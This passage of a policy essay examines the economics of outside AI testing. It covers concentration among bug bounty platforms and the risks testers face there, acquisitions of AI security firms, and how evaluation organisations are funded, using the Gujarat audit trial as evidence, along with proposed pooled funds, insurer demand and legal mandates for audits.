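Testers prefer a platform with many programmes, and companies prefer one with many testers, so a larger platform tends to attract more of both. HackerOne reported $36 million in bounties in 2021 and, according to SecurityInformed's *HackerOne*, $81 million in a more recent year. This growth is consistent with size attracting more business but doesn't prove it, because bounties were becoming more common generally.

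Crowding puts the largest platforms at a disadvantage, because programmes with more testers get more duplicate reports. Testers can also easily join several platforms, but most of the managers Plantin and Hurel interviewed had used only one. If a product's maker uses only HackerOne, testers who want to work on that product have to go through HackerOne, even if they have accounts elsewhere.

### What HackerOne's public data show

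Wachs collected 124,172 reports that 14,371 researchers had sent to 502 organisations between January 2014 and November 2021. The organisations had disclosed the details of 10,966, or about 9%. That figure overstates how much the public could see, because HackerOne's public feed listed only around 20% of all the reports it handled. If organisations disclosed none of the unlisted reports, the overall disclosure rate was below 2%.

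Companies disclosed more when they were new to the platform. They were about 2.2 percentage points more likely to disclose a report if it was among the first tenth they received, after Wachs controlled for the company, the researcher and the year. Wachs thinks new companies do this to show testers that they're good to work with, and become more selective once they have a track record. Early reports may instead describe simpler flaws, which are safer to publish.

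Testers can also show disclosed reports to employers and new clients, so a tester whose work stays secret has much less to show. About 33% of all researchers linked their HackerOne profile to a personal website or an account elsewhere, such as LinkedIn or GitHub, compared with 59% of those with at least ten reports and 79% of those with at least ten disclosed reports. Disclosure may not cause the linking, because people who want a security career may be more eager both to publish their findings and to advertise themselves.

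Researchers also concentrated on fewer companies over time. Wachs divided each researcher's reports in a year by the number of companies that received them, leaving out people with only one report. Someone who sent 12 reports to three companies would score four. The average score was between two and three in the early years and rose to nearly four by 2020 and 2021.

This is a little surprising, since Maillart and colleagues found that expected returns fall for people who stay with one programme. Researchers may accept lower returns from a company they trust to pay, or big companies may release enough new code to keep them busy. The score could also rise simply because active researchers send more reports. But the pattern suggests that many testers depend on a few clients as well as on the platform.

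### Bounty hunters as gig workers

Ellis and Stevens (2022) criticise the platforms more broadly in *Bounty Everything*, a study for the research institute Data & Society. The study draws on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts, according to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies. Ellis and Stevens describe bounty hunting as piecework in which companies pay for each flaw, on terms that vary greatly, and testers have neither the job security nor the access of the companies' own security staff. They also worry that cheap outside labour lets companies keep releasing unfinished software and leave others to find the flaws.

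Payments on HackerOne were often small. The median was $300 across the 24,091 reports for which Wachs could see a cash payment. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* quotes security researcher Matt Tait as saying he had never heard of anyone in the field quitting a job to hunt bounties full-time for the money. But Bugcrowd's chief technology officer told the magazine that bug hunting was becoming a more viable career.

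Both could be right, because $300 goes much further in some countries than in others. Of the researchers Wachs could locate, 21% were in India, the most common location, and 16% were in the United States. The lack of security matters most to the minority who live on bounties, who would also be hurt most by losing a platform account.

### Who stands between testers and AI developers

Frontier developers use several intermediaries, and sometimes none:

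| Intermediary | AI testing it handles | Who admits testers |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Anthropic's bounty and its jailbreak contest | Anthropic sets the terms; HackerOne runs the accounts |
| Bugcrowd | OpenAI's public bounties | OpenAI sets the terms; Bugcrowd runs the accounts |
| None, because the developer runs the programme | Google's AI bounty and OpenAI's applications for its biology bounty | The developer |
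| Gray Swan, an AI security company | Prize contests with models from several developers | Gray Swan, under each contest's rules |

Developers also keep adding their own events. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI is planning a security "sprint" with outside researchers.

This makes AI testers less dependent on any single platform than one might infer from the software figures. Someone who loses a HackerOne account can still report flaws to OpenAI and Google. But a tester who specializes in attacking Anthropic's Claude models can't expect OpenAI to pay for a Claude jailbreak submitted through Bugcrowd unless it also works on OpenAI's models.

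HackerOne runs Anthropic's bounty and also buys Anthropic's technology. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* describes how HackerOne uses Claude in Hai, its AI system for handling reports. If a tester disputes one of Anthropic's decisions, HackerOne mediates as both Anthropic's supplier and its customer. There's no evidence that this has affected a ruling, but a tester has reason to want a mediator with fewer ties to Anthropic.

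### Sales of AI testing firms

Larger companies have been buying specialist AI testing and security firms. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, describes bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of the year's deals. Three recent purchases went to companies that sell other products:

- Anaconda, which sells tools for building AI software, bought Enkrypt AI in August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Enkrypt's staff may now have to judge software that customers build with their owner's tools.
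- Fortinet, a network security vendor, bought Virtue AI the same month. SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026) reports that Fortinet wanted both automated testing and protection for AI systems in use.
- CrowdStrike announced in November that it would buy Dreadnode, an AI testing firm, and Fiddler AI, which monitors AI agents. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, reports that both will become part of Falcon, CrowdStrike's security platform.

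An independent testing firm can report, without hurting its own sales, that a vendor's protection doesn't work. After these deals, Virtue AI and Dreadnode belong, or will soon belong, to companies that sell such protection. They can still do good tests, but a customer should be more sceptical if either firm concludes that its owner's product is the best.

The merger of NetSPI and Synack, two security testing firms, creates less of this conflict. Disrupts' *NetSPI and Synack merge to build $200m+ offensive security platform* reports that the investment firm KKR backed the deal. The combined company's main business is still finding flaws, but clients and testers have one fewer firm to choose from.

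None of these buyers is a frontier developer. If OpenAI or Anthropic bought a firm that tested its models, the firm would become part of the developer's internal team, and competing developers would probably stop giving it access.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

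If four platforms have 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 225 + 25 = 3,650. If the two smallest merge, their combined 20% share contributes 400 instead of 250, and the index rises to 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Nobody seems to have published market shares reliable enough to calculate the index for bounty platforms. HackerOne's $81 million is self-reported, and there's no comparable total for the whole market. If all platforms together paid less than about $190 million in the same year, HackerOne's share alone would push the index above 1,800.

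Testers are also hard to count. The security magazine CSO reported, in an investigation reposted on dotat.at, that Bugcrowd claimed more than 20,000 "active researchers" but wouldn't define the term. HackerOne declined to say how many reports a typical hacker submitted. Popular Science put Bugcrowd's registered users at 300,000 in 2022. A market share based on registrations could differ greatly from one based on people who actually test.

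HackerOne's share also depends on which programmes count. Google and Microsoft each pay out well over $10 million a year through programmes they run themselves, and including those would make the share smaller. For AI testers, the concentration among buyers is more worrying. A jailbreak that works only on Claude has one legitimate buyer, so the concentration index for that market is 10,000 even if there are 50 bounty platforms.

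### What testers can lose

The most obvious thing testers lose when they leave a platform is the reputation they built there. They can link to their old profile, but a new platform may not count its points, and they can't use secret reports to show their skill. Someone with 50 valid reports might have to start again with the same limits as a beginner. This problem is likely to be worse in AI, where many of the best testers work in private programmes and can't show anyone what they found.

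A platform also has a financial reason to favour clients, because they pay it. The CyberSec Guru reports that HackerOne's 2023 terms set a default fee of 20% on rewards, and that the company has since moved towards subscriptions. Under the old terms, a $10,000 bounty earned HackerOne $2,000, so it gained when clients paid testers more. A flat subscription removes that incentive. A client that thinks the rules are too generous can threaten to cancel, but a single tester has little leverage.

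Clients may want to buy secrecy. Schneier's *Bug bounty programs are being used to buy silence* quotes the CSO investigation's claim that platforms had "pivoted to sell what willing buyers want to pay for." Katie Moussouris, formerly HackerOne's chief policy officer, was among the experts who called the result a "perversion" of disclosure. However, clients also need good testers, who may leave if the terms are bad enough. Some managers in Plantin and Hurel's study paid extra for well-written reports, including duplicates, even though the rules didn't require them to.

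Another worry is that platforms will use testers' reports to build tools that replace the testers. In early 2026 HackerOne launched a testing service that combines AI agents with human experts, and researchers asked whether it had trained the agents on their work. SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns* reports that the company's chief executive, Kara Sprague, denied it. Bugcrowd and Intigriti also said they don't train AI models on researchers' data.

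HackerOne has since said, in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026), that it doesn't use confidential reports to train or improve AI models, and that its suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, keep none of the data. But HackerOne's AI agents read reports, for example to check for duplicates. A report about another AI company's product could therefore pass through a model made by Anthropic, and both the tester and that company would have to trust HackerOne's promise that Anthropic doesn't keep the report.

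A platform that promises not to train models on testers' reports can still profit from them in other ways. The CyberSec Guru notes that HackerOne advertised a product as drawing on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data", while its technical documents described methods that experts developed without reusing confidential reports. For example, an employee could read 1,000 reports, learn which mistakes are common and write a checklist for an AI agent. The agent would benefit from the testers' work even though nobody had trained a model on their reports.

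Both large American platforms now sell this kind of automated testing. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) covers Bugcrowd's version. According to Security Boulevard's *HackerOne Unveils Agentic AI Platform to Discover and Validate Vulnerabilities Faster* (2026), HackerOne also offers agents to the independent researchers on its platform, so some testers will earn more. Sprague's *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) argues that companies will still need people to find what the models miss.

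A ban can do the most sudden damage. A tester loses one client if a company that runs its own bounty bans them, but if a platform closes their account, they can lose access to hundreds of clients at once, including some who were happy with their work. HackerOne now requires testers to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty programme. This helps keep out people who open new accounts to send more junk, but also makes it harder for someone the platform banned by mistake to start again.

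### The case for large platforms

Platforms can reasonably reply that testers would be worse off without them. Before platforms existed, a researcher who reported a flaw might get no answer, or the company might report them to the police. A platform publishes what a tester may attack, which gives the tester at least some legal protection. It also saves a tester who works for ten companies from having to learn a separate reporting system and chase a separate payment for each one, possibly in different countries.

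A large platform can also afford faster reviews. Anthropic reports that Hai cut the time to validate a HackerOne report from 20 minutes to five. Saving 15 minutes on each of the 46,947 reports that HackerOne received in March 2026 would save more than 11,700 hours of work. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October, despite record numbers of submissions. These are the companies' own figures, and validation isn't the same as payment, but slow replies were among bounty hunters' worst complaints.

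Breaking up a large platform could make testers' reputations even less portable. Hundreds of clients currently give weight to a good HackerOne record. If ten smaller platforms replaced HackerOne and each kept its own scores, a tester might have to build a new record on each one.

### Making it easier to leave

Letting testers take their reputation from one platform to another would make them less dependent on large platforms while keeping most of the benefits those platforms offer. A platform could give each tester a digitally signed statement of their record, such as 14 valid reports, two of them critical. Another platform could check the signature without seeing the reports. A developer could similarly confirm that a tester had found a universal jailbreak without revealing the prompt.

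GitHub already uses counts of past findings to decide who qualifies for its higher rewards, so companies find such information useful. They would need to agree on what "critical" means, or include enough detail in the records for others to judge. The largest platform would have the least reason to cooperate, because its scores help keep testers from leaving. But clients could require signed records in their contracts. A manager quoted by Plantin and Hurel wanted testers to be loyal to the company instead of the platform "because vendor relationships change". Portable records would make it easier for testers to follow a client to a new platform.

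Bans are harder to handle. If every platform shared them, one platform's mistake could end a tester's career, but if none did, someone who had threatened a client's staff could move to another platform. One manager described a hacker who harassed and stalked an employee after a disappointing decision. A sensible compromise would be to share bans only for serious misconduct, and only after the tester has had a chance to appeal to someone outside the platform.

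Outside appeals could also settle disputes about money. HackerOne's agents now process nearly half of all reports, and Lee writes that a person reviews an automatically closed report if the researcher comments on it. That's an easy way to correct simple errors, but the reviewer still works for the platform or the client. If a programme gets 1,000 reports a year, testers appeal 3% of the decisions to an outside expert, and each appeal costs $500, the total is $15,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. A small deposit, returned to testers who win, would discourage hopeless appeals. Testers and clients should choose the experts together.

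A public or non-profit platform would remove the need to please paying clients, but it would be much harder to build. Even governments have tended to use existing firms. The US Department of Defense, whose first bounty in 2016 drew more than 1,400 hackers and 138 reports, later appeared among HackerOne's clients in Wachs's data. A new platform would need staff to check identities, triage reports and send money abroad. It would also need developers' permission to test their models. A shared programme can also stop paying at short notice, as happened with the Internet Bug Bounty, which relied on donations.

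A smaller public service that handles only jailbreaks affecting several developers might work better. A tester would send it one report, and it would check the attack on each model, notify every affected developer and divide the cost of the reward among them. If a jailbreak with a $20,000 reward affected four developers, each would pay $5,000. The tester wouldn't have to deal with four programmes, and no developer could leave the others to pay for a discovery that helped them all. The service would need enough reserves to keep running if a developer disliked its decisions and stopped contributing.

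## Who pays evaluation organisations

Bounties can attract experts for short projects, but evaluation organisations have to pay salaries every month, whether or not their staff find anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier models, about 15 to 20 of them at Apollo Research. Most of the funding came from philanthropy and from the developers themselves. An organisation of Apollo's size may have to cut several posts if it loses one large grant or contract.

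Each source of money can bias the work or starve it:

| Source | How it can bias the work | How it can starve the work |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer tested | The evaluator wants the next contract | The developer buys only quick tests, or none |
| Free model credits | The evaluator wants to stay on good terms with the developer | Tests shrink if the credits stop |
| Philanthropy | Donors favour the risks that worry them | Grants end and donors change their priorities |
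| Government | Officials favour national priorities | Budget cuts, and salaries below what developers pay |
| Pooled industry fund | Contributors share an interest in mild tests | Members can leave a voluntary fund |
| Legally required audits | Developers look for a lenient auditor, if the law lets them choose | Price competition pushes fees below the cost of careful work |
| Insurers | Attention goes to losses that the policy covers | Insurers exclude AI risks altogether |

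### Donations, free tokens and public money

METR takes no money from AI companies. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The supporters named on its website include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the UK AI Security Institute, several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

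This policy makes hiring harder. METR's founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore needs staff who could otherwise work for a frontier developer, and has to compete with those developers' salaries using donations.

METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens don't pay anyone's salary, so they give an evaluator less reason to be lenient than a fee would. But a single attempt at a hard task can use 100 million tokens. If a developer stopped providing them, an evaluator that had planned a year's work around free use would have to cut its tests or find the money elsewhere. Evaluators could help readers judge how much they depend on free tokens by publishing what the tokens would have cost at list price. Few people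 would worry if an organisation with a $10 million budget used $200,000 of free tokens, but $5 million would be a more serious concern.

METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as crucial to pursuing the most promising research. But donors have their own interests. People who worry about losing control of AI have good reason to support METR, whose mission is to study that risk, but less reason to pay for tests of how a chatbot treats job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation already focuses too much on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. Donors may also have invested in a developer, so evaluators need a policy on investors as well as employees.

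Government funding avoids most of these problems and can pay for a large team. The UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has far less. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that public agencies often can't match private salaries or keep specialists. A new government can also change an institute's priorities or close it.

### How repeat business softens findings

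The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

An evaluator can help a client without lying. It might call a worrying result preliminary, or drop a line of inquiry that needed another month. It has a financial reason to do so even if its contract forbids any link between pay and results. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year and has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each time. If *r* is the chance of renewal, the expected number of further contracts is

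*r* / (1 − *r*) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

Suppose a harsh report would cut the chance of the next renewal to 60%, after which the chance would return to normal. The expected number of further contracts falls to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The harsh report costs the evaluator $3 million in expected income, three times the fee for writing it.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that companies can influence the evaluators they pay. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Kalkar and colleagues write that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

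### The Gujarat trial

The strongest experimental evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution control. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factories chose and paid the auditors. The scheme already had safeguards much like those that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

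These rules didn't work. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. An honest audit of a typical textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 plants in the reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

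- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants in the old system reported paying.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
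- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to repeat readings at some of those plants, without telling the auditors. They found that 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. On average, auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat readings. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary.)

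Auditors in the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of about 80%. Their readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher relative to the repeat readings, closing 50% to 70% of the original gap. About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

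Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more honestly for factories that didn't choose or pay them than for factories that did, so the reform didn't succeed merely by attracting more honest auditors.

The trial applied all the reforms together at every plant in the reformed system, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have spent about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly, while average pay rose by only 21,000. That auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings. The researchers expect the reforms to work best together, because a factory could bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and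 checks would be less effective if auditors still profited from a reputation for leniency.

### What carries over to AI

A frontier developer that hires its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest as a Gujarati factory that hired its own auditor. The trial gives good reason to think that changing who chooses and pays the evaluator would make reports more honest, and that certification and limits on repeat engagements won't be enough by themselves. Its 29% figure can't be used to estimate how dishonest AI evaluators are now, because Gujarat's auditors worked in a market where many clients wanted only the paperwork, whereas organisations such as METR publish their methods and depend on their reputation among researchers.

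Evaluators' work is also harder to check. Two people who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest red teams may find different flaws. If each has an independent 80% chance of finding a serious weakness, only one will find it 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A funder that cut an evaluator's pay after one such disagreement would often penalise the evaluator for bad luck, so it would need to look for a pattern over many tests.

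Planting weaknesses in a model, which could test people on a retainer, would be a better check here too, because the funder would know what the testers should find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper with a similar idea, where an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the developer would have to help build the altered model without warning the testers.

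Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from. If only two organisations could test a model on dangerous viruses, a random draw would achieve little and might pick the less suitable one. Random assignment would work better for common tasks that many teams can do competently, such as attacking a chatbot's filters.

The legal setting also differed. A factory that didn't submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, while most AI developers can still turn an evaluator away. Factories presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on the reports. Where no regulator can punish a developer, a more honest report has an effect only if customers, journalists or the developer's own staff act on it.

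The researchers raised the money in the Gujarat pool themselves, so the trial didn't test a fund that depends on contributions from the industry being inspected, as the proposed pools of developers' money would.

### A fund that collects from developers

Koivula and Tlaie propose such a pool. Their AI Assessment Fund would collect 0.05% of each leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company in 2025, so each would pay

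0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million, up to 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

They compare this with the fees that large American companies pay their financial auditors. Because the charge is a percentage, it grows with the industry. Several of the largest technology companies now plan to spend well over $100 billion a year, though not all of it on AI:

| Capital spending on general-purpose AI | Contribution at 0.05% |
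|---|---|
| $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million |
| $150 billion | $75 million |
| $200 billion | $100 million |

Six companies that each spent $100 billion would supply $300 million a year, about three times the UK institute's budget. At $400,000 a year per evaluator, including computing, that would pay for 750 people, more than the whole field had in January 2026. The fund would have to spend much of its early income on training, because there wouldn't yet be enough evaluators to hire.

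Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies, which own the data centres and record the capital spending. Under a strict reading of the formula, a cloud company could pay heavily while the developer whose models need testing pays little. Companies that build data centres for many purposes could also dispute what share counts as AI. Charging a percentage of all spending on computing for AI development, rented or owned, would be fairer and harder to avoid.

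### Who would choose the testers

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would select and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. A report by the forum describes outside assessments that confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise, "where appropriate". If the forum also appointed the first directors, developers would still have a large say in what got tested.

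Kalkar and colleagues propose separating developers more completely from the payment of evaluators. A public or independent body would decide which organisations qualify as evaluators. A separately governed administrator would collect compulsory fees from developers and hire evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would help run the administrator.

For each job, evaluators would submit a testing plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would rule out evaluators without the necessary skills or security, then compare the prices of the rest. A developer could object to its evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would keep a reserve to repeat tests and investigate incidents, and neither developers nor the original evaluator could veto that work.

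This would remove the $3 million penalty in the earlier example, because the developer would no longer award contracts and so couldn't withhold the next one from an evaluator that annoyed it. The evaluator would instead need to satisfy the committee, which might have its own biases. If the committee preferred familiar methods or large firms, a small group with an unusual approach could find it harder to get work than it does now, when it needs to persuade only one of several developers. Part of the fund would therefore go to newcomers and new methods.

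The proposal also forbids paying evaluators more for finding more failures, as a bounty would. The ban protects the credibility of a harsh report, since nobody can accuse the evaluator of exaggerating for money, but, like a retainer, it doesn't reward diligence. The second-year bonus in Gujarat rewarded accurate reports, whether favourable or harsh, and an AI fund could similarly pay a bonus for finding planted weaknesses.

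### Is pooled industry money still industry money?

Developers disagree about many things, but they all benefit from tests that are cheap and rarely delay a release. A pool stops one company from punishing one evaluator without stopping all the companies from underfunding the pool. A voluntary fund with six equal members would lose a sixth of its income if one left, and its managers would know which findings might provoke that. Kalkar and colleagues describe several existing bodies that have faced the problem:

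| Body | Who pays | What protects its independence |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers | The law compels payment, and a government agency oversees the board |
| US Food and Drug Administration, for drug reviews | Drug companies, since 1992 | The agency decides whether a drug is safe |
| Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms | Meta, initially $130 million over six years | Meta can't take the money back from the trust, and trustees must agree before a member's contract ends |
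| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Separate committees evaluate projects without the sponsors |
| International Accord, on safety in clothing factories | Brands that have signed it, on a sliding scale | Fees follow a common scale |

The Oversight Board and the International Accord still depend on companies' goodwill, because Meta could stop adding money to the trust and brands can refuse to sign the Accord. Compulsory fees are much safer. Companies could still lobby legislators for lower fees, but they would have to do it in public, and a fund that held a year's spending in reserve could keep operating during a dispute.

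Evaluators can still use industry money despite the objection. It is reasonable for developers to pay, since they create the risk and profit from the products. If the law sets the fee and outsiders appoint the people who spend it, a developer has little more influence over its evaluator than a taxpayer has over a tax inspector. Koivula and Tlaie's voluntary version would be weaker, but companies could start it without waiting for a law. They also suggest philanthropic donations, which would help keep it running if a company left.

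### AEF-1 and other independence rules

Until a fund exists, most rules are meant to limit the harm when developers pay evaluators. In December 2025, eight organisations including METR, the research institute RAND and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the forum's first standard, AEF-1, says that payment shouldn't depend on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. The forum recommends AEF-1 as a baseline for contracts, which the parties otherwise negotiate privately each time.

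If every evaluator requires the same basic terms, a developer can't choose one with weaker terms. Disclosure also helps readers judge when to be sceptical, but it doesn't reduce an evaluator's dependence. The organisations that the standard governs also wrote it, and developers don't have to hire evaluators that follow it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter rules, under which an audit firm would keep its auditing separate from consulting and avoid relying on any one client for a material share of its income. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. The proposal sets no number for AI because an evaluator with only a few AI companies as clients could not meet either limit. If it earned all its income equally from the six companies that signed the White House's AI accord in September 2026, each would provide about 17%. It would need at least seven equal clients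 to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. Evaluators could meet these limits by also testing AI for hospitals or banks, or by combining fees with grants.

Consulting is the other obvious risk, as Andersen's fees show. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. This could soon matter, because in September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting company Accenture. A large consultancy can supply far more staff than a non-profit, but it may also hope to sell a developer other services or sell the developer's products to its own clients.

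*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for public registers of auditors' financial interests and for an oversight body that inspects audits and can revoke an auditor's accreditation. It recommends no payment model because there is little evidence about which would work best. It called for progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026, but Kalkar and colleagues' account of the field in November suggests there had been little. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work from its proposals, though some of them would also lose business under stricter rules.

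### Insurers as customers

An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know how risky the developer's models are, and loses money if an evaluator is too lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore considers insurers, like regulators, a promising source of payment. One precedent is the association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. Koivula and Tlaie trace back to it the TÜV inspection companies, which now certify products from cars to medical devices.

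Boiler explosions were frequent enough for insurers to learn from, and each did limited damage. An AI disaster could cost far more than any policy pays out. Suppose a test would lead to repairs that cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving to society is $250 million. If the insurer's liability stops at $1 billion, its expected saving is only $5 million, so it won't pay more than that for the test. It may also decline to pay for tests of harms that seldom lead to successful claims, such as an AI system helping a government track its critics.

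Insurance should work better for ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's records. Even then, a developer has little reason to buy cover unless it expects courts to hold it responsible. Insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from policies. Where regulators agree, insurance no longer creates demand for testing.

### Demand created by rules

Companies that must have an outside assessment will pay for one even when donors lose interest. Several governments have written rules that either require outside assessments or license the people who do them:

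| Rule | What it requires | Does it oblige developers to use an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations | Yes, for companies that sign, if they can find qualified evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | An annual independent audit of compliance, from 2028 | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | A state agency designates qualified verification organisations | No |
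| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | A pilot in which the state selects up to five such organisations | The pilot tests systems against standards set by the state |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026 | An assessment every six months by licensed organisations | Yes, for large frontier developers, if Congress passes it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An external auditor for each company that signed | No, because the accord is voluntary |

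The EU Code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The Code's exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator could also excuse many missing tests while there are so few evaluators.

The Illinois law requires a developer to "retain a third party", so the developer chooses the auditor. Gujarat's old system had the same basic arrangement. Illinois could keep the requirement but have a state agency assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fees. California's system for designating organisations could supply such a list, although California doesn't require anyone to use it.

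The White House accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, creates the most immediate demand for external auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord originally gave no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

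Each company will hire an auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor might check, which is a little odd. An ambitious auditor could use that month to influence the standards. But six companies are looking for auditors at once in a field with very few experienced people, and a company in a hurry may choose a large accounting or consulting firm that can start immediately. Kalkar and colleagues worry that a voluntary accord of this kind will weaken independent verification.

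### Whether a mandate pays for red-teaming

A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what it promised or what the law requires, while a red team looks for dangers that nobody has listed. The Illinois law clearly creates paid work for compliance auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the law's requirement for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". One of those requirements is that the developer publish a framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

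An auditor could therefore check a specific promise of outside red-teaming, such as 1,000 hours before each release, by asking for the contracts and the testers' notes. Current frameworks are much vaguer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A developer could commission almost no outside testing and still argue that it had kept its promise.

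Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence and is one of Kalkar's co-authors, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Under the Illinois law, an outsider will assess the company, but the company will still set much of what it is assessed against.

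The EU Code comes closer to funding red-teaming because it calls for outsiders to evaluate the model itself. But an evaluator could satisfy a request for "model evaluations" by running a standard set of questions, which is cheaper than having experts attack the model for weeks. The White House accord could fund either kind of work, depending on each company's contract.

Price competition will favour cheaper, less thorough evaluations unless a rule prevents it. Suppose a check of documents costs $200,000, and adding 4,000 hours of open-ended testing at $200 an hour brings the total to $1 million. If either satisfies the law, a developer that only wants to comply will buy the document check alone. In Gujarat, competition of this kind drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements.

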